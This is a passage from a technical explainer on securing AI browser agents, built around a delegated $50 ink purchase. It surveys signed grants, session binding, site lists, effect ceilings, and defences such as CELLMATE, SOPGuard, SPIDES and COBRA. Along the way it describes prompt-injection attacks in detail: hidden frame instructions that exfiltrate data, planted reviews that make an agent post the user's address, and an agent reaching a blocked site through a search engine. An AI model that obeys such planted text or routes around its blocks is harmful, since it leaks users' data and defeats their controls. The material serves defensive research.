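4. The browser computes *s* = Sign(*q*, *L* ‖ *c* ‖ *H*(*B*) ‖ *H*(*R*)), where *L* is a label reserved for these proofs.
5. The enforcement point checks that *Q* matches the fingerprint in the grant, that *s* is valid under *Q*, and that *c* is the challenge it has just issued.

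Without the fresh challenge, an attacker who had recorded an earlier proof could send it along with the copied grant. Without *H*(*R*), a proof made for the ink order could be used with a different order. If the model provided the public key in step 2, it could supply an attacker's key.

When the enforcement point is part of Ana's browser, it can check directly that its own profile holds the right key, so most of this exchange is unnecessary. The exchange matters when the shop or another remote service checks the grant, because a remote service can't inspect the browser profile on her laptop.

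RFC 9449 defines a standard version of this exchange for web access tokens, called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). The token contains a fingerprint of the client's public key. With each request, the client sends a small signed record containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a digest of the token. The server may also require the record to include a nonce chosen by the server, which acts as the challenge. Without the nonce, someone with brief access to the key can sign records with future dates and use them later.

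DPoP's signature doesn't cover the body of the request, which usually contains the details of an online order. A proof for sending an order to `https://shop.example/orders` would therefore be as valid for a $500 basket as for a $48 one. Step 4 includes *H*(*R*) to rule that out.

### Protecting the login session

A thief who steals Ana's session cookie can load it into another browser, where no enforcement point is running, and shop as Ana without needing her grant. Binding the grant to her browser doesn't prevent this, so the login session needs its own protection.

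W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), a working draft from the web's main standards body, describes a way to tie a login session to one browser. After Ana signs in, the shop asks her browser to register a key pair for the session and gives it a short-lived cookie. Once the cookie expires, the browser holds the next request until it has proved to the shop that it still has the private key and received a new cookie. A stolen cookie works only until it expires, so if the shop sets a ten-minute lifetime, a thief can use it for at most ten minutes. The shop has to add two addresses, one for registering keys and one for refreshing cookies, but can keep the rest of its login system.

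This protection doesn't limit Ana's agent, because the agent acts in her browser, which refreshes the cookie for the agent's requests just as it does for hers. The shop learns only that the browser still has the key it registered. It doesn't learn which computer she is using, because the draft guarantees sites nothing about the particular device or its condition.

The session and the grant should use different keys. W3C warns that sharing one key across sites can harm privacy because it may let them recognise the same person. If shop.example and pay.example both checked Ana's grant, they could recognise her by its `browser_key`. Using a new key for each grant would prevent them from linking one errand to the next.

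Neither key protects Ana from malicious software already running on her laptop under her user account. The security chip may keep the private key from leaving, but the software can probably still ask the chip to sign. The W3C draft explicitly excludes this attack from its aims. According to the draft, tying the session to a key should still help somewhat, because an attacker who has to keep working on the victim's computer is easier to detect than one who takes a cookie and leaves. The method also can't help if the attacker was present when the browser registered its key, because the session may then be tied to a key the attacker owns. For the same reason, Ana should register her browser with the issuer before she gives an agent access to it, and the agent should have no way to register another.

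### The grant on another machine and in another extension

Suppose the agent has leaked Ana's grant, and a stranger loads it on another computer. At a shop that doesn't check grants, the copy is useless because the stranger has no session for Ana's account, and anyone who had one could order without a grant. The copy is dangerous where software accepts it as authority. This could happen if the shop checks grants itself, or if Ana has an old desktop that is signed in to her personal account and trusts the same issuer. In both cases, the enforcement point requires a signature on a fresh challenge, and the order fails because the other computer doesn't have the key.

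If another extension in Ana's own profile obtains the grant and submits an order with it, the browser signs the enforcement point's challenge with the profile's key. The proof is valid, so the browser key doesn't stop this order. The key shows which browser made the request, but not which program inside the browser asked for it.

To stop the second extension, the enforcement point must tie the grant to one caller and identify that caller by something the caller can't control. CapSeal does this for programs outside the browser. A trusted program called a broker holds the user's passwords and keys and performs approved actions for the agent. The agent receives only a handle, a reference that is valid for one session on one local connection. When a program connects, the broker gets the identity of the connecting process from the operating system, so a program can't gain access by identifying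 itself as the agent. The broker then accepts a request only if the session is active, the handle has not expired, the message is fresh and unused, and the agent is within its quota of calls.

Jin and colleagues tested the prototype on web requests and on SSH, a protocol for running commands on remote machines. When prompts tried to extract a web API key, the key leaked in every trial of the two comparison systems and in none with CapSeal. That is good evidence for keeping secrets away from the agent, but little evidence about the session binding. No system in the tests, including the two without CapSeal's protections, performed an unauthorised action, and none of the six test scenarios involved replaying a handle from another process. The binding adds little delay, as CapSeal added a median of 0.15 milliseconds to a web request.

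CapSeal's method doesn't carry over directly to Ana's browser. The operating system can tell the browser from other programs, but it can't reliably tell two extensions in the same browser apart. The browser therefore has to attach the sender's identity to each message, and the enforcement point has to accept the grant only from the agent's extension.

Even then, the other extension may be able to send the agent instructions, as LayerX did in the ClaudeBleed demonstrations. The request then comes from the permitted extension, so it passes both the browser key check and the caller check. Ana's best protection is again a separate profile, this time with no extensions except the agent's.

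### Agents with a session of their own

If a website can't tell Ana from her agent, it can't restrict the agent without also restricting her. According to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents*, only 23% of merchants can clearly identify traffic from AI agents.

Token Security, which sells security software, faced this problem with its own agent, Rehearsal. The agent answers customers' questions by operating the company's platform in their browsers, where it opens pages, applies filters and fills in forms. Token responded by letting the agent do less than its user can, according to Playtech's *Un agent AI creat pentru securitate a încălcat toate regulile de protecție*, which draws on a report in The Hacker News. Rehearsal can view dashboards but not change them. It can't save anything without the person's approval, and it leaves secret fields empty. The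 platform dims and locks the page while the agent is working and logs every action, including those it blocks.

This is the company's own account, and it doesn't include test results. Token could make these changes because it built both the agent and the website. Ana's agent and shop.example come from different companies, so they need an agreed way to exchange the same information.

Meta and Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, published draft 0.1 of the Personal Agent Protocol, known as Poppy, in October 2026. Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* summarises the draft. A company publishes a file describing how agents may connect. The customer signs in on the company's own page and chooses whether the agent may view the account, make changes or both. The agent then receives a short-lived signed token. If it browses the company's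 website, the agent's browser proves which session it belongs to, and the company sets a cookie that carries the agent's permissions from page to page.

This would solve Ana's account problem, because she would sign in to her personal account and the shop would give the agent a session for that account alone. The session would also be hard to steal. *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps*, a vendor's announcement carried by Help Net Security, describes software that uses DPoP to tie Poppy's tokens to the agent's key. The software also records the customer and the agent separately, so a shop can cut off the agent without signing Ana out.

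Under the draft, a company may let the agent sign in with the customer's email and password. An agent that knows Ana's password can sign in as her elsewhere and avoid the limits. The draft's choice between viewing and making changes is also too coarse for her order, because permission to make changes might cover a new delivery address as well, unless the shop sets narrower rules. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* lists limits on specific actions among the possible later additions.

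The protocol has reached version 1.0 since the draft. Sierra's *Bret Taylor*, a list of posts by the company's co-founder, dates this version to 13 November and describes it as enabled for every merchant on Shopify, which hosts online shops. Four days later, PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) found that three Shopify shops were still publishing files for version 0.4, which an agent built only for 1.0 can't use. Signed approvals, and payments tied to them, were still planned. Poppy can therefore provide the delegated session, but Ana would still need a grant to set the $50 limit and allow only one order.

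### When another company runs the browser

Ana's grant names a key on her laptop, but some agents run on other computers. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp US only* reports that Meta's Muse agent has its own cloud virtual machine and web browser. If Ana used such an agent, `browser_key` would identify a browser on the operator's computer. The key would still stop a stranger from using a copied grant on a different machine, but it would not restrain the operator, which can use the key, read the cookies and replace any enforcement point that runs on the same machine.

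Signing in through such a browser also gives the agent more access than a single purchase requires. Peter Horadan, who runs the identity company Vouched, says in Biometric Update's *A world of powerful AI Agents needs new identity framework* that once a customer types an airline password into the window of ChatGPT's agent, ChatGPT has a valid session with the airline.

If the browser runs in the cloud, the check has to run somewhere the browser's operator doesn't control, which for an online order is the shop. Ana would sign in from her own phone and have the shop issue the cloud browser a delegated session for her personal account. She would also approve the grant on her phone, with an issuer the operator doesn't run, and the shop would compare the order with the grant. The operator could still misuse its session and its key, but only within the limits that the shop enforces. The approval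 screen should name the company that runs the browser instead of saying "your profile on this laptop", which would be false.

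## Keeping the agent to the allowed sites

Ana's grant lists two sites, shop.example and pay.example. The rule browsers use to keep websites apart restricts the code inside web pages, and an agent isn't part of any page. So Ana's agent could read her bank balance in one tab and type it into a form in another, and the browser would treat this as if Ana had done it herself.

### The same-origin policy

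The same-origin policy stops code on one site from reading the pages of another. A browser tells sites apart by their origin, which is the scheme, host and port of a web address. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, write the origin of a page *w* as *o*(*w*) = (scheme, host, port). When a script on page *k* asks for data from page *s*, the browser allows it only if *o*(*k*) = *o*(*s*). All three parts must match exactly, so a script on `https://shop.example/ink` gets these results:

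| Page it tries to read | Result |
|---|---|
| `https://shop.example/basket` | Allowed |
| `http://shop.example/basket` | Refused, different scheme |
| `https://www.shop.example/basket` | Refused, different host |
| `https://shop.example:8443/basket` | Refused, different port |

The same-origin policy has never stopped people from copying text between sites, because a person who copies and pastes has chosen to move the data. An agent can move data between sites without anyone choosing to. Whatever it reads on one site stays in its history when it opens the next, where it can type the text into a form. The browser doesn't block this because no script has read across origins.

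Wang and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how easily an attacker can exploit this. The agent did a task on a page with private data, such as a mock bank or pharmacy, and then visited a second site that contained planted instructions to write that data into the page. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, copied out exactly the data the attacker wanted in about two thirds of 150 runs.

Some leaks happened without an attacker. The researchers put a private page inside a frame, which displays one web page within another, and asked the agent to type a summary of everything it saw into a text box on the outer page. In the open-source browser BrowserOS, the agent copied the private data every time with all three models they tried. It leaked nothing when it visited the two pages one after the other and neither contained planted text.

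### Seven browsers tested

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven products in late January and early February 2026. They built test websites on two domains and asked each agent what it could see and do there.

| Browser and agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types when the user asks | Typed when the page asked |
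|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
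| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

An agent that can read a frame from another site and type into the page can copy data from that site into the page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this attack on ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode. A malicious page displays another site in a frame and contains hidden instructions to include the frame's contents in any summary of the page and to enter the summary into a form that submits itself. When the user asks for a summary, the agent sends the other site's content to the attacker.

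They also made the theft work in the opposite direction, with a frame taking data from the page around it. This version is more worrying because sites with private data usually prevent other sites from displaying them in frames, while many ordinary pages display frames from advertisers. An advertisement on Ana's checkout page could collect her name and address this way.

Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the same theft, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who were not trying to develop sophisticated attacks, found no planted text that worked on them. In the simple test in the last column of the table, the user told the agent to do what the page instructed. Those three agents refused because their models had learned to, and better-written text might have got past them. The study therefore gives little evidence of how often an attack would succeed, though it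 reveals a good deal about how these browsers are built.

The agents had other abilities that matter for a list of allowed sites. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome, the extension in the ClaudeBleed disclosure, could read passwords displayed as dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own code inside pages and inside frames from other sites. When asked which animals a fictional Alice liked, Comet combined answers from pages it had visited earlier in the experiments.

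Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the report and replied thoughtfully. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include an end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the researchers wrote the paper. In it, they recommend that people avoid agentic browsers for now. On the study's website, they single out Claude for Chrome for particular caution because it can run code in pages. These products update often, so some entries in the table have probably changed.

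### The site list for Ana's order

The enforcement point must handle the servers that supply a page's pictures and scripts, as well as the sites where Ana's grant lets the agent read or act. Loading a picture from a server doesn't give the agent permission to visit that server.

| Address or content | Decision | What breaks if the rule is too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| `https://shop.example` | Read and act | The agent can't shop |
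| `https://pay.example` | Read and act | The agent stops at payment |
| Pictures and scripts from `https://img.shop-cdn.example` | Load as part of the shop's pages, never open as a page | Products have no pictures, and buttons may not work |
| Redirect to an unlisted address | Block and tell Ana | Payment fails if her bank wants confirmation on its own site |
| Payment frame from `https://pay.example` | Treat as pay.example | The card form is missing |
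| Any other frame | Hide from the model and block clicks | Delivery-slot pickers and "I am not a robot" tests may fail |
| `https://help.shop.example` | Block unless listed | The agent can't read the help pages |
| `https://shop.example.refunds.example` | Block | Nothing |

The shop's entry covers only one origin, so if the shop moves customers to `https://www.shop.example` when they sign in, that address needs its own entry. The simplest way to find such addresses is to record which origins an ordinary purchase uses and have Ana approve the ones where the agent has to read or act. The model shouldn't supply these addresses once it has started reading reviews.

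Ana could also leave pay.example off the list and make the payment herself once the basket is full. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which Chrome's agent tries to pause before a purchase and either asks permission or has the user complete the step.

**Image servers.** Nobody can expect Ana to know which servers store the shop's pictures. If the enforcement point is in the browser, it can let the shop's pages load files from other servers, because the shop already decides what its pages contain. If a check receives only a stream of requests, it can't always identify the page that caused each one, so its list has to name each server. An agent that works from screenshots also reads any words in the pictures, so "load only" does not protect the model from hostile text in a picture.

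**Redirects.** A redirect is a reply that sends the browser on to another address. The enforcement point has to check every address in the chain before the browser contacts it. If it checked only the final address, a server earlier in the chain could already have received data included in its address. If a redirect leads to Ana's bank so that she can confirm the payment, she should complete that step herself, because adding the bank to the allowed sites would give the agent access to her account just to confirm one payment.

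**Embedded frames.** The enforcement point judges a frame by its own origin, not that of the surrounding page. If the model receives screenshots as well as text, the software has to withhold a disallowed frame's text and also blank out the frame in the screenshot. Roesner and Kohlbrenner concluded that Atlas in Agent Mode apparently saw embedded frames only as images, as did Claude for Chrome when the frames came from other sites. When an agent clicks at a position on the screen, the software has to find out which frame is there before it lets the click through.

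**Look-alike subdomains.** The address `shop.example.refunds.example` belongs to the owner of `refunds.example`, but a loose pattern like the one in Firma's example would accept it. The enforcement point should parse the address with the same code the browser uses and compare the whole host. An entry such as `*.shop.example` would reject this address but accept every real subdomain, including one the shop may have handed to a help-desk company or a forum.

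### Reading and acting

Suppose Ana also wants the agent to compare prices at prices.example before it orders. The agent needs to read that site but not fill in forms there, so the site's entry would have only the "read" right.

Even reading a page can send data out, because the browser has to request the page and the address in the request can carry data. If planted text causes the agent to open `https://prices.example/search?q=12+Hill+Road`, the owner of that site receives Ana's street, even though the agent has typed nothing. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a system that tracks how data moves through a browser agent, puts navigation in the same class as clicking, since either can send data out or do something in the user's account. It also treats filling in a form as sending data, whether or not the agent submits the form.

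According to Parker, Chrome allows the model to write only addresses that are known and public. For a read-only site, Ana's enforcement point could similarly let the agent open a fixed start page and the links already on the site, but block any address the model writes. This would rule out the site's search box, so the agent would have to browse by category.

### What Chrome does today

Google calls its version of a site list Agent Origin Sets. In the design Parker describes, each session has two sets of origins. The agent may read content from read-only origins, and it may also click and type on read-writable ones. Data from either set can go only to the read-writable origins. If a frame's origin isn't in either set, the browser doesn't show the frame to the model.

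A gating function decides which sites belong in the sets. When the agent wants to open a new site, a separate model checks whether the site is relevant to the task before Chrome adds it. The same model runs when a page moves to a new site by itself. It doesn't receive the content of web pages, so instructions planted in a review can't reach it directly.

Chrome can add sites to its list during an errand, while the list in Ana's grant stays as she approved it. Chrome's design is therefore much less likely to break a checkout that passes through an unexpected address. But it relies on a model to decide what counts as relevant, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner wrote that it was unclear how that decision is made or how well it stands up to malicious input.

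Parker says that Google's initial version tracked only the read-writable set, to avoid blocking too much before Google had seen how people used it. That may be why Chrome with Gemini could still read frames from other sites when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it a month or two later. In *Future Mode Part 2*, a Google post from August, Berschadski (2026) again says that Chrome limits an agent to origins relevant to its task, but does not mention a separate read-only set.

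### The Chromium proposal of November 2026

Google's engineers have also proposed a permission system for agents that control the browser from outside. Infobae's *Google prepara nuevas restricciones para frenar a los agentes de IA* (24 November 2026) reports that they announced the plan to Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. The system would extend the WebDriver BiDi protocol. W3C's working draft *WebDriver BiDi* (2026) defines the protocol as a way to control browsers remotely. Developers have mainly used it to test websites, and it gives the controlling program broad power.

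In the proposal, an agent would start with restricted permissions and request access to particular pages or functions. TecnoAndroid explains that accessing a site and interacting with its pages would require separate permissions, so a user could let an agent read a site but not click or type there. In another example, the agent can move freely around a shop, but the browser stops it from continuing to an outside payment site. The browser would apply these limits even if the agent treated the action as permitted.

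Coluna da Manhã's *Google busca limitar el uso de IA en Chrome por posibles riesgos*, a secondary and weaker source, adds that a control list would set the pages the agent can visit, the commands it can run and the events it can receive, everywhere or in particular tabs. The user could pause the agent, withdraw a permission or end the session.

None of this had shipped when Infobae reported on it. The engineers had posted an "intent to prototype", which Chromium requires before developers add code for a new feature. Releasing the feature to users requires a separate "intent to ship". Google had given no release date and had not confirmed that the feature would reach Chrome. Other browsers could adopt it if it became part of the WebDriver BiDi standard, but so far that is only an aim.

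The proposal would cover the `sites` part of Ana's grant fairly well, but not the rest. Infobae notes that once a user allows clicks on a page, the system might not distinguish a button that moves forward from one that deletes information. The proposal would presumably also miss agents that don't use the protocol, such as one that runs as an extension or moves the computer's pointer.

### Where to put the check

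Ana's site list could be enforced in four places, which differ in how much is visible from each. In any of them, the check should apply to every request, not only to the agent's own command to open a page, because Meng and colleagues found that blocking the navigation tool did not keep an agent off a site.

| Place | Coverage | Detail | What can interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network proxy | All traffic that passes through it, from any program | The host, and more only if it decrypts the traffic | Connections that go around the proxy |
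| The browser itself | Every tab, frame, click and request in that browser | Origin, frame, type of action and, if the browser can tell, who started it | Flaws in the browser, or malicious software on the laptop |
| Extension | Most pages and requests in one profile | Page content and request addresses | Other extensions, and anyone who can switch it off |
| Automation wrapper | Requests from the browser that it starts | Site and type of request, and sometimes the agent's commands | Code running in the same program |

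A network proxy is a program that passes a computer's traffic on to the internet. It is hard to bypass if the laptop has no other connection to the internet, and nothing on a web page can alter it. But, like the operating system, it normally receives only encrypted traffic to shop.example, so it can't distinguish one action there from another. It also can't hide a frame from the model. If Ana uses the same browser during the errand, the proxy can't separate her requests from the agent's, so it would also block her mail.

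An extension can read far more of each page, but it shares the page with other extensions. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* quotes Google's guidance that extensions with permission for a site can run their own code to change its pages. Another extension could therefore alter the evidence the check relies on, such as the order total.

OpenApe Browser, built on the automation tool Playwright, is an automation wrapper, which is software that starts a browser and controls it on behalf of another program. It checks every web request the browser makes, including requests for images, scripts and background data, against three kinds of rules. An "allow" rule lets the request through, and a "deny" rule ends it with a network error. A "grant required" rule holds the request until someone approves it, and the approval can be valid for one use. OpenApe's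 network proxy accepts the same rule format, so a developer could use one list of rules for both.

Of the tools described here, this wrapper is the closest to a ready-made enforcement point for Ana's order, though it would need work. The rules in its documentation name sites and request methods such as POST, the usual method for submitting a form. They have no field for an amount or an account. If Ana required a grant for each POST to shop.example, the wrapper would probably stop the agent at the basket and the search box as well as at the order, because shops use POST for many things. The browser signs in with a delegation token instead of running in her own profile, which makes it easier to keep the office account out.

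OpenApe Browser also gives the program that uses it direct access to the underlying Playwright session, so an agent that can write and run code in that program could probably switch off the interception. The wrapper protects Ana only if the agent is limited to sending it a fixed set of commands. Zverev and colleagues, whose checks also run in a Playwright-based system, always block the two Playwright tools that run arbitrary code, because no one can tell beforehand what the code will do.

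The browser is the best place for Ana's check because it tracks which frame a click falls in and which page started a request, and it can keep content from the model as well as block actions. But she has to wait for a browser company to build the check there. Until then, the most workable choice is a wrapper that starts a separate browser, with a proxy behind it that blocks everything except the listed sites and the servers they load from.

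### Hostile text and leaks on an allowed site

The planted review in Ana's story is on shop.example, which has to be on the list of allowed sites. Zverev and colleagues point out that one origin can contain the shop's own text, strangers' reviews and the customer's private messages, and that only the shop knows which is which. A review can trigger a purchase if the software trusts the whole origin, but software that distrusts the whole origin has to ask Ana before every step that matters.

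An attacker can also get her data through an allowed site. Shop.example has forms for reviews, questions to sellers and a public profile. A planted instruction could make the agent read her saved address in her account settings and post it as a product question. The agent would send the address only to shop.example, and the attacker could then read it on the product page.

Checks based on origin don't catch this. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents, and Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard to do this. It labels everything the agent reads with its origin, passes the label on to whatever the agent writes from it, and asks the user before any of it goes to a different origin. In the researchers' own benchmark, it cut the leaks to zero and added about 2% to 6% to the running time. But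 an address that goes from one page of shop.example to another keeps the same label, so SOPGuard doesn't ask the user.

Zverev and colleagues tested SOPGuard in a closed network of 28 mock websites against 56 attacks, some of which leaked data within a single site. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker dictates the model's output once it has read hostile text. Between 53% and 73% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. SOPGuard was designed to stop data from crossing between sites, so many of the successful attacks were outside its scope. The figures also don't measure how easily hostile text would fool the models in practice.

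An origin rule can also be too strict. Of the 56 ordinary tasks in the same test, 22 required moving data between sites, such as collecting specifications from several shops into a notes app. Ana's order would require this too if pay.example requires her address, and SOPGuard would interrupt her to confirm the transfer.

SPIDES instead uses labels that a website's operator puts on parts of each page. A shop would mark reviews as untrusted and a saved card number as readable only by the customer and the shop. The software replaces both with placeholders before the page reaches the model. The agent can request a review, but after that it needs the user's approval for any consequential action. SPIDES stopped all 56 attacks with each of five models, and the agents completed 67% to 86% of the ordinary tasks. It requested an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard.

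The method depends on shops labelling their pages correctly. It also identifies permitted readers by origin, so it can't distinguish every recipient within one site, and Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that it may allow some leaks there. For example, shop.example is allowed to read Ana's address but also hosts the public question form, so the method might not stop the agent from posting her address in that form.

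A site list also has no effect on what the agent already remembers. If it read Ana's mail yesterday and its memory carries over, it can type the contents into a form on shop.example today without opening the mail site. She should start the errand in a new conversation with memory turned off.

In W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), the minutes of a discussion among browser developers, one participant suggested a fixed "outer envelope" that includes the set of sites an agent may act on for a given request. Another objected that a site within the envelope could still persuade the agent to buy a slightly more expensive product. The first replied that this was less frightening than a shop, or a stranger commenting on its site, being able to read the user's email. Ana's list protects her email as long as the agent has none of it in memory. The list can't stop the agent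 from posting her address as a product question, because that request goes to the same origin as her order. To block the question and allow the order, the enforcement point needs information about what each request does.

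## Setting and enforcing a ceiling on effects

The `effect` field in Ana's grant sets the effect ceiling, which is the most consequential kind of action the grant allows, with a limit on its amount where one applies. The field has to distinguish ordering her ink from posting her address as a product question, because both send a request from her personal account to shop.example.

### Seven classes of effect

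A simple way to set a ceiling is to rank actions by how much harm they can do:

| Class, from least to most serious | Example at shop.example | Limits a grant could add |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open the order history | Which pages or records |
| Draft | Fill the basket, or write a review without posting it | Which site holds the draft |
| Change | Edit the saved delivery address | Which setting, and its new value |
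| Submit | Send the shop a return request | Recipient and contents |
| Publish | Post a review | Place and exact wording |
| Spend | Order the ink | Total, payee and number of orders |
| Delete | Close the account | The exact item, and how many |

The ranking is reasonable for these examples but does not hold in general. Reading a medical record may do more lasting harm than posting a comment, because the author can delete the comment but nobody can make a reader forget the record. Deleting an empty wish list matters less than spending $50.

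A ladder would also give Ana's agent too much power. If a ceiling of "spend" included every less serious class, the agent could edit her delivery address and post reviews. The planted review on the ink page contains an instruction to change that address. Her grant therefore has to represent a list of allowed actions: reading product pages, filling the basket and placing one order.

Such lists are only partially ordered. One list is narrower than another if the second allows everything the first does, so "buy for at most $50" is narrower than "buy for at most $100". Neither "read the medical record" nor "post a comment" is narrower than the other. Meng and colleagues require the policies for each site to form a partial order. Software can then pick the narrowest policy that covers a task without deciding whether posting a comment is worse than reading a medical record.

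*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents in which an agent may act without asking if the software can undo the action, as with a recorded file edit, or if a permission token already limits what the action can affect. Other actions go to a second model for review and, if the two models find no safer way to do the work, to a person. An order for ink is hard to undo, but Ana's grant limits what it can affect, so the test would allow it once she has approved the grant. The test does little to protect private data, because it counts reading as something the software can undo. A separate rule prevents any process that can read private data from also sending it.

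A class of effects is more useful when the grant adds details. In *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe each effect by properties including who acts, the operation, the resource, the recipient and the quantity. For Ana's order, these are her personal account, a purchase, printer ink, shop.example and $48. The description is the same whether the agent uses the "Place order" button, a "Buy again" link or a programming interface, so all three should get the same authorization decision. The grant also has to limit the number of orders, because two $48 orders would each pass a $50 limit.

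### What a click means

Ana's grant limits purchases, but her agent acts through clicks and keystrokes. A click at a given position might open an email or delete it, depending on the page, the window size and how far the agent has scrolled. Security engineers call this mismatch the semantic gap. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a policy as "expressed at a different abstraction level than where it can be enforced".

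Ordinary computers narrow the gap by dividing control between layers of software. The operating system controls which files a browser may write, and the browser, which has more information about websites, controls which cookies go to which site. An agent that works by clicking on what a page displays has no comparable layer where "buy" and "delete" are separate operations.

Button labels don't reliably show what an action will do. "Continue" may open a delivery form on one page and place an order on the next, and pressing Enter may do the same thing as clicking. Blocking one of the agent's tools isn't reliable either, because an agent can reach a page by more sequences of actions than anyone can list and block. Meng and colleagues started from a real attack on OpenAI's Operator agent, in which text in a GitHub issue contained instructions to fetch the user's private email address from Hacker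 News, a discussion site. When they blocked the agent's command for opening Hacker News directly, the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

### How CELLMATE checks a request

CELLMATE, which Meng and colleagues proposed in December 2025, checks a browser's HTTP requests rather than the clicks that cause them. On the code-hosting service GitLab, for example, a POST request to the address ending in `/-/user_settings/ssh_keys` adds a login key to the user's account, whichever button or shortcut triggered it. The prototype is a Chrome extension and works with any agent that uses the browser.

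Most requests have no readable label, so the website supplies an agent sitemap that maps requests to named actions. An entry matches a request by its method, its address and, if necessary, its contents. The paper's example for Amazon includes these entries:

| Request | Action |
|---|---|
| GET to the basket page | ViewCart |
| POST to the basket | UpdateCart |
| POST to the final step of checkout | PlaceOrder |

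Website developers or other trusted parties then write policies that allow an action, deny it or allow it under a condition. The policy `purchase_amount_leq` applies to PlaceOrder and calls a short function that compares the order total with a maximum. The total doesn't appear in Amazon's order request, so the sitemap also gives its location on the checkout page. The extension reads the total there and stores it, because the page is gone by the time the browser sends the order.

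Setting up a task takes three steps:

1. A language model reads the user's request and names the websites the task requires. If the request names no site, CELLMATE grants nothing.
2. For each site, the model reads the request and the site's list of policies. It picks the smallest sufficient set and fills in values such as a maximum of 50.
3. A dialog shows the user the chosen policies, their descriptions and the values. The user can correct them before approving, and they then stay fixed until the user changes them.

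The model used in the first two steps reads only the user's words and policies from trusted authors, not web pages, so a review planted on a page can't influence its choice. The model can still make a mistake without being manipulated, which is why the third step matters.

### The evaluation

Meng and colleagues tested the policy-choosing model and the request check separately.

| What they tested | Size of the test | Result |
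|---|---|---|
| Blocking attacks | 12 scripted attacks on GitLab | All 12 blocked |
| Choosing policies | 149 retail, 36 travel and 24 version-control tasks | 94.4% to 100% correct |
| Choosing policies and filling in values | 32 retail and 5 travel tasks | 81.3% to 96.9% correct for retail, and all 5 for travel |
| Delay | 30 trials of an 11-step sequence of page loads | 7.25% with 100 sitemap entries, 10.1% with 200 and 15% with 300 |

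The attacks came from WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against browser agents. When the researchers ran WASP, the injections succeeded less than 17% of the time with every model, too rarely to test a defence well. The researchers therefore wrote scripts that attempted the attackers' goals directly, as if an injection had already taken control of the agent. The active policies let the agent read and write GitLab issues, and the scripts tried actions such as deleting a project or adding an attacker's login key.

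Each of those goals required an action that the policies forbade, so the 12 blocks confirm that the check works but provide little evidence about attacks that use permitted actions. The researchers left out WASP's Reddit attacks because those attacks mostly misuse a permitted action, ordinary commenting. They also did not measure how many ordinary tasks an agent completes with the check running, which they considered infeasible with existing benchmarks.

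Tests of policy selection used Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The headline figure of more than 94% covers only the choice of policy, but the value matters just as much for Ana. On retail tasks with values to fill in, Gemini got the policy or a value wrong in 6 of 32 cases. A common error was leaving out a value that the request only implied. In another case, a model confused a wish list with a shopping basket because the request mentioned a price limit. Ana avoids most of this risk because the trusted interface shows her the $50 limit before she approves it.

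CELLMATE adds little delay in practice. The page loads took 13.9 seconds without it and 16.0 seconds with its largest sitemap, and an agent usually spends far longer waiting for its language model.

### Tests of the same idea in 2026

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) later measured the sitemap's contribution more clearly. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues built COBRA around a modified version of CELLMATE's request check and ran all 21 WASP attacks, including those on Reddit. A list of allowed sites stopped the five attacks that sent a request to another site, but not the 14 that misused the permitted site. With sitemaps for GitLab and Reddit, COBRA stopped all 19. The other two sent exactly the kind of request the user had authorized and differed only in the meaning of the text, which no rule about requests could catch.

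COBRA also limits when the agent can use a permission. Before the agent opens any page, a planning model writes a program with branches, such as "if the displayed price is at most $50, buy". This model has read only the user's request and approved site descriptions. A second model reads the screen but can't alter the program. Each branch has its own permitted requests and values, which expire when the program leaves that branch. Under CELLMATE, by contrast, all approved permissions stay available throughout the task, so text in a review could lead the agent to use one at the wrong point.

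The two papers seem to disagree about attacks that push an agent onto the wrong branch without giving it a new instruction. Meng and colleagues say CELLMATE neutralizes these attacks because it never relies on what the page displays to interpret an action. That is right when the wrong branch needs a forbidden request. But CELLMATE would still allow an order for the rival's $44 cartridge, because that order uses a permitted request.

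None of the 199 attack cases in Zingrillo and colleagues' own test set succeeded against the full COBRA system. When they switched off the protection that each case was designed to test, 87.6% succeeded. COBRA is less flexible than an ordinary agent, because its planner has to anticipate pages it hasn't seen. On 361 computer tasks, most of them in desktop programs, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA. The loss of flexibility would affect Ana's errand less than most tasks, since shop checkouts follow a familiar order.

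### Ana's $48 order and a $53 order

Suppose shop.example publishes a sitemap. For Ana's grant, the enforcement point would turn it into a table of decisions:

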